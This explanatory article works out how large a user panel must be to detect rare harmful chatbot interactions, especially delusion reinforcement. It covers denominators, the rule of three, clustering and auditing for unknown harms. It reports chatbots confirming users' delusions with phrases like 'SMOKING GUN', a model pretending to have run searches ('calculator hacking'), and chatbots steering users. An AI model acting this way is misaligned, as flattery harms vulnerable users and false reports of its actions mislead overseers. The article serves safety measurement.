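# How large a user panel must be to detect rare harmful AI interactions

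## What counts as a rare harmful interaction, and what it means to detect one

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude every week, and a small fraction of those conversations do serious harm. News reports, lawsuits and clinical case reports describe users who came to believe that they were prophets, or that someone was spying on them, while a chatbot agreed. Some of these users killed themselves or attacked other people. Researchers, companies and governments want to know how common such harm is, whether it is growing and how much of it the chatbots cause. Answering these questions requires observing users, but it is hard to say how many because the harm is rare.

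Suppose a harm appears in 0.07% of users in a given week. A research group that follows 10,000 people can expect about seven cases a week. Whether that is enough depends on what the group counts as a case and what it wants to learn. The rate is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but signs of illness in a user's messages don't establish that a chatbot caused harm.

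### Risky replies and harm

Much of the concern centres on delusion reinforcement, in which a chatbot confirms or builds up a user's fixed false belief. The standard American psychiatric manual defines a delusion as a belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. Psychosis is broader and can also include hallucinations and disorganized thought, so Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "AI delusions" to "AI psychosis" in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

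*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations in which Claude reinforced users' belief in a conspiracy against them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, users presented technical glitches and coincidences as proof of the conspiracy, and Claude answered with phrases like "SMOKING GUN" and "100% certain". Users then took each confirmation as further proof.

A transcript can contain a risky reply, meaning one that could plausibly hurt the person who reads it. Harm is the effect on that person's life, such as a hardened belief, lost sleep, a broken relationship or a hospital admission. A risky reply may cause no harm, as when a chatbot agrees with an odd belief that its user holds lightly and soon forgets. Delusional beliefs are fairly common in the general population, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points to preoccupation, conviction and distress as the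 features that make some of them a clinical matter.

Tests of chatbots measure risky replies. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*, in Psychiatric News, describes a study in which Shen and colleagues gave psychotic prompts to several versions of ChatGPT. Every version produced inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies, at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable for clinical or public health use. This result doesn't show how many people were harmed. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* that identifying manipulative language in a reply does not establish that it influenced anyone's decision.

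Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that a user can also deteriorate over days or weeks without a single overtly unsafe message, through compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people. A reader cannot reliably infer a mental state from a transcript, because some of the patients at highest risk say the least, and two users in very different conditions may write much the same words.

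Using only the text of conversations, Sharma and colleagues graded each one for "reality distortion potential" and separately looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief. They found severe potential, a grade that covers both confirmed delusions and fabricated information, in 0.076% of conversations, and signs of actual distortion in 0.048%. They searched for those signs in every conversation with at least moderate potential, so the second group is not simply a subset of the first. They treat the 0.048% as a probable lower bound because people who act on a false belief may never come back to tell the chatbot.

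### Rates and their denominators

Interpreting a rate of chatbot harm requires knowing its denominator, which could be messages, conversations, users in a week, users over a year or patients. Published figures use most of these.

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States, Bergson and colleagues found 28 cases of psychosis linked with chatbot use among 215,712 mental health patients, as reported in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) gives the share of online discussion about chatbots that concerned delusions, with a warning that this is not true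 prevalence.

| Event counted | Denominator | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT messages | 0.01% | OpenAI |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users active in a week | 0.07% | OpenAI |
| Severe reality distortion potential | Claude conversations | 0.076% | Sharma and colleagues |
| Delusional thinking | User messages in the logs of 19 people who reported harm | 15.5% | Moore and colleagues |
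| Apparent worsening of illness | Psychiatric patients in central Denmark | about 0.07% | Aarhus University |
| Psychosis linked with chatbot use | Mental health patients at Vanderbilt, December 2022 to April 2026 | 0.013% | Psychiatric News |
| Concern about delusions | Online discussion of ChatGPT | 2.56% | *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* |

OpenAI's two figures describe the same kind of event, but the weekly share of users affected is seven times the share of messages, because affected users also write many ordinary messages. A researcher could expect to find one such message in 10,000 random messages, or seven affected users among 10,000 followed for a week.

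The length of the period changes the figure even more. Prevalence is the share of people who show the harm in a stated period, and incidence is the rate at which new cases appear. In the panel of 10,000 with seven cases in any week, the yearly prevalence is still 0.07% if the same seven people are ill all year. If seven new people fall ill every week and recover within days, 364 members, or 3.6%, have had an episode by the end of the year. A weekly figure alone can't distinguish long illness in a few people from brief illness in many.

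The Danish 0.07% matches OpenAI's only by coincidence. The Danish figure is a share of people already in psychiatric care and counts apparent harm that a clinician happened to write down, whereas OpenAI's is a share of all users and counts signs in text, whether or not the chatbot did anything wrong. The different denominators may also explain some of the disagreement about how serious the problem is. Platformer calculated that 0.07% of OpenAI's more than 800 million weekly users comes to 560,000 people. Yet the psychiatrist John Torous, in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), recalled expecting a wave of patients that never came. At the Vanderbilt rate, a clinic with 5,000 patients would expect fewer than one case in more than three years.

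### What "detect" can mean

Detecting a harm can mean seeing at least one case, estimating how common it is, noticing that it is becoming more common, or showing that the chatbot caused it, and each of these tasks needs a different sample.

Seeing a case requires finding only one affected person, and the sample doesn't have to be representative. The case report *You're Not Crazy* documented the phenomenon in a psychiatric journal by describing a single patient with new-onset psychosis. Moore and colleagues used data donation, in which users export their conversation history and consent to share it with researchers, and sought out people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. The 391,562 messages from their 19 participants can show in detail how a delusional conversation develops, but they can't be used to estimate how many users have one.

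A clinician or a program must still recognise the case. Any such detector has a sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and a specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. The preprint of the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, illustrates the difficulty. A keyword search and a check of diagnoses identified 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. After reading the notes, raters judged that 28 had AI psychosis. Another 17 had used chatbots in a neutral way, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

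Estimating the rate of harmful interactions requires more than detecting one. The sample must resemble the population of interest, researchers must know the denominator, and there must be enough cases that one or two more would not change the estimate much. If a panel recruits whole families or online groups, its members will resemble one another, and each extra person will add less information. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering or unequal sampling increases the number of people needed. With a design effect of 2, a panel of 10,000 provides only as much information as 5,000 people chosen independently.

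To detect a rise, researchers need at least two measurements made in the same way. Even then, a move from seven cases to nine may be chance. A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real change of a given size, and it is low when events are rare. A change in measurement can also look like a change in how often harm occurs. The Danish team saw a clear increase in record entries about harmful chatbot use, but its leader, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, attributed part of it to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. OpenAI cautions that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones.

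Showing that a chatbot caused the harm takes more than counting cases. Some users would develop delusions in any given week even without a chatbot, and researchers have to estimate this background rate from a comparison group or from earlier records. The direction of cause and effect can also be unclear. Heavy chatbot use might bring on psychosis, early psychosis might lead to heavy chatbot use, or sleeplessness might contribute to both. Sarma, a researcher at UCSF, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a case in which the clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

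In the Vanderbilt records, too, the chatbot rarely set off new symptoms. In 64% of cases it amplified symptoms the patient already had. That is still harm, but measuring it requires knowing how ill those patients would have become without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the published reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

### Sentinel surveillance

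Public health agencies have faced a version of this problem for decades. One of their methods is sentinel surveillance, which means closely watching a chosen set of people or sites to learn about a larger population. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006) describes the usual arrangement, in which a fixed sample of reporting sources agrees to report every case of specified conditions. Influenza is the standard example, and 47 of the 48 general-practice networks in *The Sentiworld project* track influenza-like illness.

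In the European system, selected general practitioners, usually 1 to 5% of the physicians in a country or region, report how many new patients they see with influenza-like illness or acute respiratory infection, according to ECDC's *Sentinel surveillance*. They also swab the noses or throats of some of these patients, and a national laboratory tests the swabs to check how far the symptoms reflect influenza. Austria and Slovakia have counted cases this way since 1960. Because much the same practices report under the same definition each week, a jump in the numbers probably reflects a change in the disease rather than in who is reporting. The networks also measure the ordinary level of illness. WHO's *Protocol for national influenza sentinel surveillance* gives this as a main purpose, because health officials need background rates and trends to judge whether an outbreak is unusual.

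All this works because influenza is common. If 50,000 people in a country visit a doctor with flu symptoms in one week, a network with 2% of the doctors will see about 1,000 of them. If a new disease has only 20 patients, spread evenly across the country, the same network has roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing any of them. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* rates sentinel systems as excellent for large problems but says they may be insensitive to rare events, which may emerge anywhere in the population.

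The same logic applies to a panel of chatbot users, but the coverage is far thinner. Ten thousand people out of 800 million is one user in 80,000. This hardly affects estimates of a rate, since their precision depends on the number of cases in the sample and not on the fraction of the population covered. But it makes the panel much less likely to catch a new kind of harm while it still affects only a thousand people worldwide.

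"Passive" has different meanings in public health and software. In public health, passive surveillance means that an agency waits for hospitals and clinics to send in reports, while active surveillance means that its staff go out and ask for them. People who work on software tend to use "passive monitoring" for scanning a platform's traffic without asking users anything. A company that scans every conversation is therefore passive in the software sense but not in the public health sense, because it doesn't wait for reports.

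### Four ways to watch

A user panel is a fixed group of people who agree to let researchers observe their AI use or survey them over time. The researchers choose the members in advance and can read their chat logs and ask them about sleep, mood and medical care.

In platform-wide monitoring, a company automatically scans all its users' conversations or a random sample of them. Sharma and colleagues did this when they classified 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

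Clustered-risk sampling means sampling more heavily from groups or settings where researchers think harm is concentrated. For delusion reinforcement, one such group might be people in a first episode of psychosis, who made up 61% of the Vanderbilt cases.

A spontaneous report is an account of harm that a user, relative or clinician sends in without being asked. They can send it to a clinic, regulator, company or support group such as the Human Line Project, a non-profit that passed on some of the chat logs in Moore and colleagues' study.

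## How panel size follows from the rate of harm

Supporters of all four approaches agree on how to calculate panel size. It depends on how common the harm is, here 0.07% of users in a week, and on what the researchers want to learn. The simplest calculation assumes that the panel is a random sample of users, that harm to one user doesn't change the chance of harm to another, and that the detector makes no mistakes. Real studies rarely meet these assumptions, and correcting for that usually requires a larger panel.

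### Seeing one case

Let p be the share of users who show the harm in a given week. One randomly chosen user has a 1 − p chance, or 99.93%, of not showing it. For n users, the chance that none of them shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one case is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 users this comes to about 50%, and with 10,000 it is 99.9%. To find the number that gives a 95% chance, set the expression equal to 0.95 and solve for n:

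n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.0007, the panel needs about 4,280 users. Epidemiologists use the same formula when they look for new variants of a virus. In *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance*, Wohl, Lee and colleagues (2023) calculate that a laboratory needs 149 genetic sequences for a 95% chance of finding a variant that causes 2% of infections.

Because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, the number of people needed is close to 3/p for any rare harm. Detecting a harm that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as many people. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, a panel of 10,000 would see at least one case in only 63% of weeks.

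### When no case appears

The same calculation can be run backwards to find the highest rate that could plausibly have produced a result of no events. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described a shortcut for this, the "rule of three", in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of n people shows an event, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) derives the rule by finding the rate that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no events. The approximation works well for samples above about 30.

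If a panel of 10,000 users has no cases in a week, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be 240,000 people.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example is a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive a new one had such a reaction. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the new dye's risk, which is twelve times the old dye's risk. Even if the new dye were as dangerous as the old one, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

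Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations. The smaller series had higher limits because they provided less evidence that the surgery was safe, not because the surgery was more dangerous.

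Observing no failures can be misleading, as a recent experiment with known failure rates showed. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) gave three small language models a software tool that failed at random, at rates Mao set between 1 in 5 and 1 in 10,000. At the three lowest rates, all 1 in 1,000 or lower, the tool never failed. Mao attributed this to the limited number of trials and ran a second experiment with guaranteed failures.

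An upper limit is also a poor guess at the actual rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that researchers should combine a result of zero cases with what they already know. For the new dye, they start from the old dye's average risk and assume a 95% chance that the new risk is below five times that. After 167 patients without a reaction, their 95% upper limit is 0.11% instead of 1.8%, and their best estimate is 0.022%. The method's weakness is that its answer depends on the starting assumption. A small panel with no cases of delusion reinforcement would reassure a research group that already believed it was very rare, but not a more worried group.

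The rule also assumes that the researchers would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) combines the rule with a careful search. Clinicians read 600 conversations to find out how often the safety system of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, missed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The conversations were drawn at random from those of consenting users, whether or not software had flagged them. If reviewers find no missed cases in 600 conversations, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

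### Counting and comparing cases

Researchers need a larger panel to see several cases than to see one. Suppose they want at least ten a week, so that they can compare how the conversations developed. A panel that averages ten cases a week would produce fewer than ten in 46% of weeks. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least ten, researchers need a panel that averages almost 16, which takes about 22,400 users.

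Measuring the rate is much harder. For a 95% confidence interval that reaches a distance d either side of the estimate, Wohl and colleagues give the standard formula:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a rate of 0.07% to within a fifth of its value, or between 0.056% and 0.084%, requires a margin of error d of 0.00014 and a panel size n of about 137,000. The panel would contain about 96 cases. Precision depends on the number of cases, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many people.

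The last task is to tell two rates apart, for example among users of two different chatbots. If 0.07% of one group and 0.14% of the other are affected, the formula is:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to 80% power. Each group needs about 33,600 users, which would yield about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. This difference alone would not show that the chatbot caused it, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

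| Aim | Rate of 1 in 1,000 | Rate of 0.07% | Rate of 1 in 10,000 | Cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See at least one case (95% chance) | 3,000 | 4,280 | 30,000 | 3 |
| See at least ten cases (95% chance) | 15,700 | 22,400 | 157,000 | 16 |
| Measure the rate to within 20% either way | 96,000 | 137,000 | 960,000 | 96 |
| Tell the rate from double that rate (80% power), per group | 23,500 | 33,600 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |

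A panel of 10,000 is therefore more than twice the size needed to find a case at a rate of 0.07%, but far too small for the other three aims. It would produce an average of seven cases a week, and the count would vary by chance between 3 and 12 in about 19 weeks out of 20. It would reach ten in only about one week in six. If the count were exactly seven, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.03% to 0.14%. With two such panels, one for each chatbot, there would be about a one-in-three chance of detecting that one rate was double the other.

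Tests of AI models before release have the same problem. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful replies. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that testers need 4,670 prompts for each model to detect a fall in harmful replies from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts, which gives testers about a 23% chance of detecting that fall, even with a more lenient test that looks only for an improvement.

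### Whether time can replace people

Ten thousand people followed for a year provide 520,000 person-weeks of observation. How much these help detect rare harm depends on whether the harm keeps affecting the same users or affects new ones over time.

Suppose that the users affected in one week are no more likely than anyone else to be affected in the next. Each person-week is then a new chance to see a case, and researchers can collect the 4,280 person-weeks they need by following about 83 people for a year. Now suppose that the same 0.07% of users are affected in every week of the year. The chance that a panel of 83 people includes any of them is less than 6%, however long researchers follow the panel. Researchers would again need 4,280 people, and following them beyond the first week would not reveal any new cases.

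Reality probably lies between these extremes. If an episode lasts D weeks on average and new ones begin at a steady pace, about p/D of users start an episode each week. Assuming nobody has more than one episode, the share of users affected at some point in T weeks is about:

p × (1 + (T − 1)/D)

The table applies this to a year, with the first and last rows giving the two extremes.

| Average length of an episode | Share of users affected during the year | People to follow for a year for a 95% chance of one case |
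|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3.6% | 83 |
| 4 weeks | 1.0% | 310 |
| 10 weeks | 0.43% | 700 |
| 26 weeks | 0.21% | 1,440 |
| The whole year | 0.07% | 4,280 |

Morrin and colleagues' clinical accounts of people who deteriorated over days or weeks suggest that a week is too short for many cases. But these people became ill enough for somebody to notice, so we can't use their cases to estimate the average duration.

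Two kinds of data would settle the matter. Researchers could measure the yearly share of affected users with the same detector used for the weekly share, then compare the result with the table. They could also take everyone flagged in one week and check how many are flagged again one, four and twelve weeks later.

A company could follow cases across a very large number of accounts, whereas a panel of 10,000 would have about seven cases to follow from any one week. But if a user stops using the chatbot, researchers running a panel can ask why. A company can't tell from its logs whether the person has recovered, been admitted to hospital or moved to another chatbot.

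Following people for longer also reveals harm that takes months to develop, which adding more people can't do. In a published guideline, the US drug regulator, the FDA, expects about 1,500 people in all to take a new drug before approval, many of them briefly, and wants at least 100 to take it for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the FDA uses the rule of three again and treats the result as reasonable assurance that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year. It acknowledges that the choice of 100 is largely a matter of judgement.

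### Many conversations from the same user

Researchers often count conversations instead of people, and conversations are much easier to collect in large numbers. But a user who discusses a delusion with a chatbot on Monday is likely to return to it on Tuesday, so the second conversation adds less information than one from a stranger would. The standard formula for the design effect corrects for this:

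design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of conversations per user, and r measures how alike one user's conversations are. If r is 0, they are no more alike than conversations from different users. If r is 1, either all of a user's conversations show the harm or none does.

If 500 users each donate 20 conversations, and the correlation r between conversations from the same user is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 10,000 conversations then give about as much information as 3,450 independent ones. If 0.07% of conversations show the harm, researchers need about 4,280 conversations, each from a different user, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. With 20 conversations per user, they need about 12,400 conversations from 620 users.

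Collecting more conversations from the same users soon adds little information. Their conversations can never be equivalent to more independent conversations than the number of users divided by r, which is 5,000 for these 500 users. If r is again 0.1, the 391,562 messages from Moore and colleagues' 19 participants would be equivalent to about 190 independent messages for estimating how often something happens in messages generally.

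The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and researchers would have to estimate r from their own data. The correction is also approximate. Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the clustering directly, but notes that both methods show that clustering makes a sample more likely to contain no cases.

Kaur also gives an example of how published figures can obscure the problem. When Anthropic tested Claude 2, an early version of its chatbot, it sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful reply, but not the share of the 1,640 replies that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience.

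The formula also applies when each person is observed for many weeks. If the same people are affected all year, r is 1 and the design effect for 52 weeks is 52, so a year of data from each person gives only as much information as one week.

### Cases the detector misses

With a detector that has 60% sensitivity, only 0.042% of users will appear to be affected when the true share is 0.07%. To compensate, researchers divide the number of people they need by the sensitivity. This raises the requirement of 4,280 users to about 7,130, and the 137,000 needed to measure the rate to 228,000.

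The same correction applies to unusable records. In one of Wohl and colleagues' examples, researchers need 109 complete genetic sequences but only 80% of attempts succeed, so they must start with 137 samples. If 80% of panel members shared their conversations and the detector caught 60% of cases, a research group would need about 8,900 members to see one case.

Following people for longer can help even when no new cases arise, because the detector has more chances to catch existing ones. A detector that catches 60% of affected users in any one week would catch 97% of them within four weeks if its misses were random from week to week. But a detector that reads only text could miss the same quiet users every week, and neither a longer study nor a larger panel would correct that.

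Uneven detection can also make a harm look more common than it is. Wohl and colleagues consider a variant that causes 2% of infections but leaves more virus in the body, so tests detect it more often and more of its samples are good enough to sequence. It therefore makes up 2.7% of the usable samples, and finding it takes 109 sequences instead of 149. But anyone who used the 2.7% to estimate how common the variant was would overestimate it. Similarly, if users with delusions write more conversations than other people, researchers who sample conversations at random will find these users sooner but overestimate how many there are.

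Dividing by sensitivity accounts only for missed cases. It does not correct for false positives, which can easily outnumber the true cases when a harm is this rare.

### Harms that nobody has named

So far this section has assumed that researchers know which harm they are looking for. Few people were looking for delusion reinforcement when ChatGPT was new, and the next serious harm may be just as unfamiliar. Rose (2026) points out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events that never occurred during development are likely to become prominent after release because so many people use language models. A harm that affects one user in a million each week would reach 800 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, but a panel of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of including any of them.

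An unfamiliar harm is also harder to recognise. A reviewer may dismiss one strange conversation and notice a pattern only after seeing several. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) account for this in their calculation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their team at OpenAI takes real conversations with an existing model, cuts each off after one of the user's messages, and has a new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team repeats the audit on real traffic to check whether the first audit missed anything.

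The team calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for the second audit to almost certainly find it. They assumed that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. They allowed a 5% risk of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each kind. For a 99.5% chance that a kind appears at least ten times, it must appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size. The team had about 700,000 replies, so the threshold for each kind was 20 in 700,000, or 0.00286%.

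If one appearance were enough, the rule of three would put the threshold for one kind of misbehaviour at about 0.0004%. The actual threshold is almost seven times higher because the misbehaviour has to be recognised as something new, and because there are ten kinds of it to allow for.

For a panel of 10,000 users observed for a week, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. A new harm that affected 0.07% of users would be well below that, and lowering the threshold to 0.07% would take a panel of about 28,600 people. Even in OpenAI's much larger sample, the rate of one known harm was less than twice that sample's threshold. Unacceptable mental-health content appeared 5.2 times in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, one of the models in the study.

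The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that an audit never overlooks anything that appears ten times. Encouragingly, Williams and colleagues' method found "calculator hacking" in an earlier model, GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as though it had run a search. But this misbehaviour was fairly common, and they describe the evidence as limited. They accept that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. Delusion reinforcement is also difficult to detect this way, because the method generates only one new reply per conversation and the harm often builds up over dozens.

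Another approach is to estimate the combined probability of everything not yet seen, which statisticians call the missing mass. The classic method is the Good–Turing estimator, which dates from 1953. A naturalist, for example, would divide the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of animals seen to estimate the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species. If researchers read 10,000 conversations and found 12 kinds of harm that appeared once each, they would estimate a 0.12% chance of finding a new kind in the next conversation.

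The usual error bounds for an estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next session brings a new kind of failure, hold only if the researchers fix the sample size in advance. Someone who checks after every session and stops as soon as the result looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit that remains valid however often the tester checks. The method uses an imaginary gambler who bets that the missing mass is already below some level. The gambler gains a little with every session that brings no new kind of failure and loses when one appears. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to profit while the missing mass is still above that level, so a large fortune is good evidence that it has fallen below it.

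They tried the method on records of people using AI coding assistants, which contained 538 kinds of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. If no failures had turned up, 30 sessions would have given the same assurance by the rule of three. The method took about a hundred times as many because new kinds kept appearing. Letting a language model label most of the sessions cut the number that needed a fully reliable label to 896, but raised the total to 8,943.

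Ten percent is a very loose limit for a serious harm, and lowering it to 0.07% would take a tester more than 4,000 sessions even if nothing went wrong in any of them. The missing mass is also the combined probability of every harm not yet seen, so 0.07% could be a single harm as common as the one in the running example, or 70 different harms that each occur in one session in 100,000. It doesn't measure how severe those harms would be. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can limit the expected damage if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited harm.

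Kaur includes severity in the calculation, but only for a harm that testers can already define and score. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's rate of harm is equally likely to be p, which is unsafe, or half of p, which is acceptable. The regulator also considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. It should then approve the model only if a test that finds no harm shifts the odds toward the acceptable rate by a factor of 100. This requires at least 915 independent trials if p is 1%, 9,204 if p is 0.1%, and 92,097 if p is 0.01%. If p is 0.07%, Kaur's formula gives about 13,150 trials, somewhat more than the panel of 10,000.

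These figures show how strong the evidence from zero cases would be, but a panel would rarely record zero. If the true rate were the acceptable 0.035%, a panel of 13,150 users would have an average of between four and five cases in a week, and only about a 1% chance of none. A regulator who insisted on zero would therefore reject almost every acceptable chatbot. It would be more useful to ask which of the two rates better explains the number of cases observed.

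## The case for a standing panel of users

The calculations above assume that researchers can observe the people in their sample. But chatbot companies hold nearly all the records of conversations between users and chatbots, and outsiders mostly see summaries. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames much of the resulting ignorance on the companies' deliberate secrecy.

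The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, argued in August 2026 that clinicians lack the data to study how chatbots affect people over weeks and months. It cited the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. Parts of his conversations became public only because his family sued OpenAI. The Center advised the family's lawyers, so it is not neutral, but its point about access to data does not depend on who wins the case.

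Ideally, the Center wants companies to let researchers query their records, because these cover enormous numbers of real users of the latest models. It also wants people to donate their own conversations on a large scale, because researchers can start collecting them without any company's agreement.

### What a panel offers

According to the Center for Humane Technology, researchers usually need inside contacts to get company data. They have to trust that the data are complete, and they may hesitate to publish unflattering results if they hope to be invited back. Panel members can instead give researchers their records directly. Researchers still depend on the company to provide an export function, although in Europe Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to the personal data that a company holds about them. Researchers also often use the same companies' models to classify the records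 they collect.

A panel also has a known denominator, the number of people enrolled. Morrin and colleagues want to move the debate about chatbots and mental illness "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". They propose that clinicians briefly report suspected chatbot-related episodes, invite the patients to donate transcripts, and link these to health records of admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Their scheme starts with people who are already ill, so it would give a rate only if researchers also knew how many chatbot users the clinics served. A user panel enrols people before anyone knows who will come to harm, so seven cases among 10,000 members would already be a rate. Members could also agree to have their health records linked in the same way.

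Each company sees only the conversations people have with its own chatbot. If a user takes a delusional conversation from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI can no longer follow the case and Anthropic may count it as a new one. Such moves may be common. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied 408 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories and found that 76.5% of them used another chatbot or AI service more than once a month. But they did not collect those other histories, and most donation studies cover only ChatGPT. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) used a donation tool that accepts both ChatGPT and Claude histories, but only 52 people took part.

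Users who donate their chat histories can supply years of conversations at once. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries. The histories contained 138,231 conversations, an average of 461 per person over nearly two years. By contrast, nearly 95% of users in WildChat, a public collection of 4.7 million conversations, appear only once. The full histories showed that ChatGPT increasingly steered its users. The share of conversations in which a user followed at least one of its suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

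These donors wrote most of their messages before they had any reason to expect a researcher to read them. Users of WildChat's free chatbot know that it will share their conversations, which may change what they write. A standing panel would have the same weakness after the first donation.

Finally, researchers can ask panel members questions that a transcript doesn't answer. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, gave 766 donors a standard questionnaire about depression, and 195 of them, about a quarter, scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms. The team then tested whether software could identify these people from the language in their chats, and the best version did only slightly better than chance. Given one person who had reached the threshold and one who hadn't, it would rank them correctly about 59%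 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only about a third of the people it flagged had reached the threshold.

Panel members can also report what happened after they stopped using a chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of people who used the companion chatbot Character.AI, 108 of the 439 who answered the follow-up had stopped using chatbots.

### How a panel would work

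Researchers have built similar panels for social media. In 2020 The Markup, a news organisation, began paying a panel of more than 1,000 Americans to install software that captured what Facebook showed them, in a project called Citizen Browser. That year Mozilla released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let volunteers report YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. Mozilla at first relied on volunteers to notice and report problems, whereas The Markup recorded what its panel saw whether or not anyone complained, so it could calculate how often something appeared.

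Recruitment for a chatbot panel would probably begin on a website such as Prolific or Clickworker, where people do paid online tasks. Existing studies usually admit only regular users. Karnam and colleagues, for example, required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. That suits a study of habits, but a panel meant to represent all users would also need to admit light and new users.

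Recruits must then understand what they are agreeing to share. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) told participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that they could withdraw, that the study would collect their complete histories, and that it would never publish the raw conversations. Participants also confirmed that the account was their own. When Sehgal and colleagues asked earlier donors for a second kind of record, the consent form said only that the researchers might use a coded identifier to connect responses to "prior research records". A panel that planned to link conversations about delusions to hospital admissions would need a more explicit form.

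Members can supply their conversations in two main ways. They can export their whole ChatGPT history with its built-in function and upload the file, which is simple and reaches back years, but they can delete conversations beforehand. Or they can install a browser extension that works while they chat. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes one that detects a conversation with a chatbot, immediately prompts the user to reflect on it, and prompts them again when they later write or read email on a related subject. A panel could use a similar extension to ask members about sleep or certainty on the same day as a worrying conversation. The extension's trial had only eight participants, lasted two weeks, and required Chrome on a personal computer, so the extension would miss conversations on a phone.

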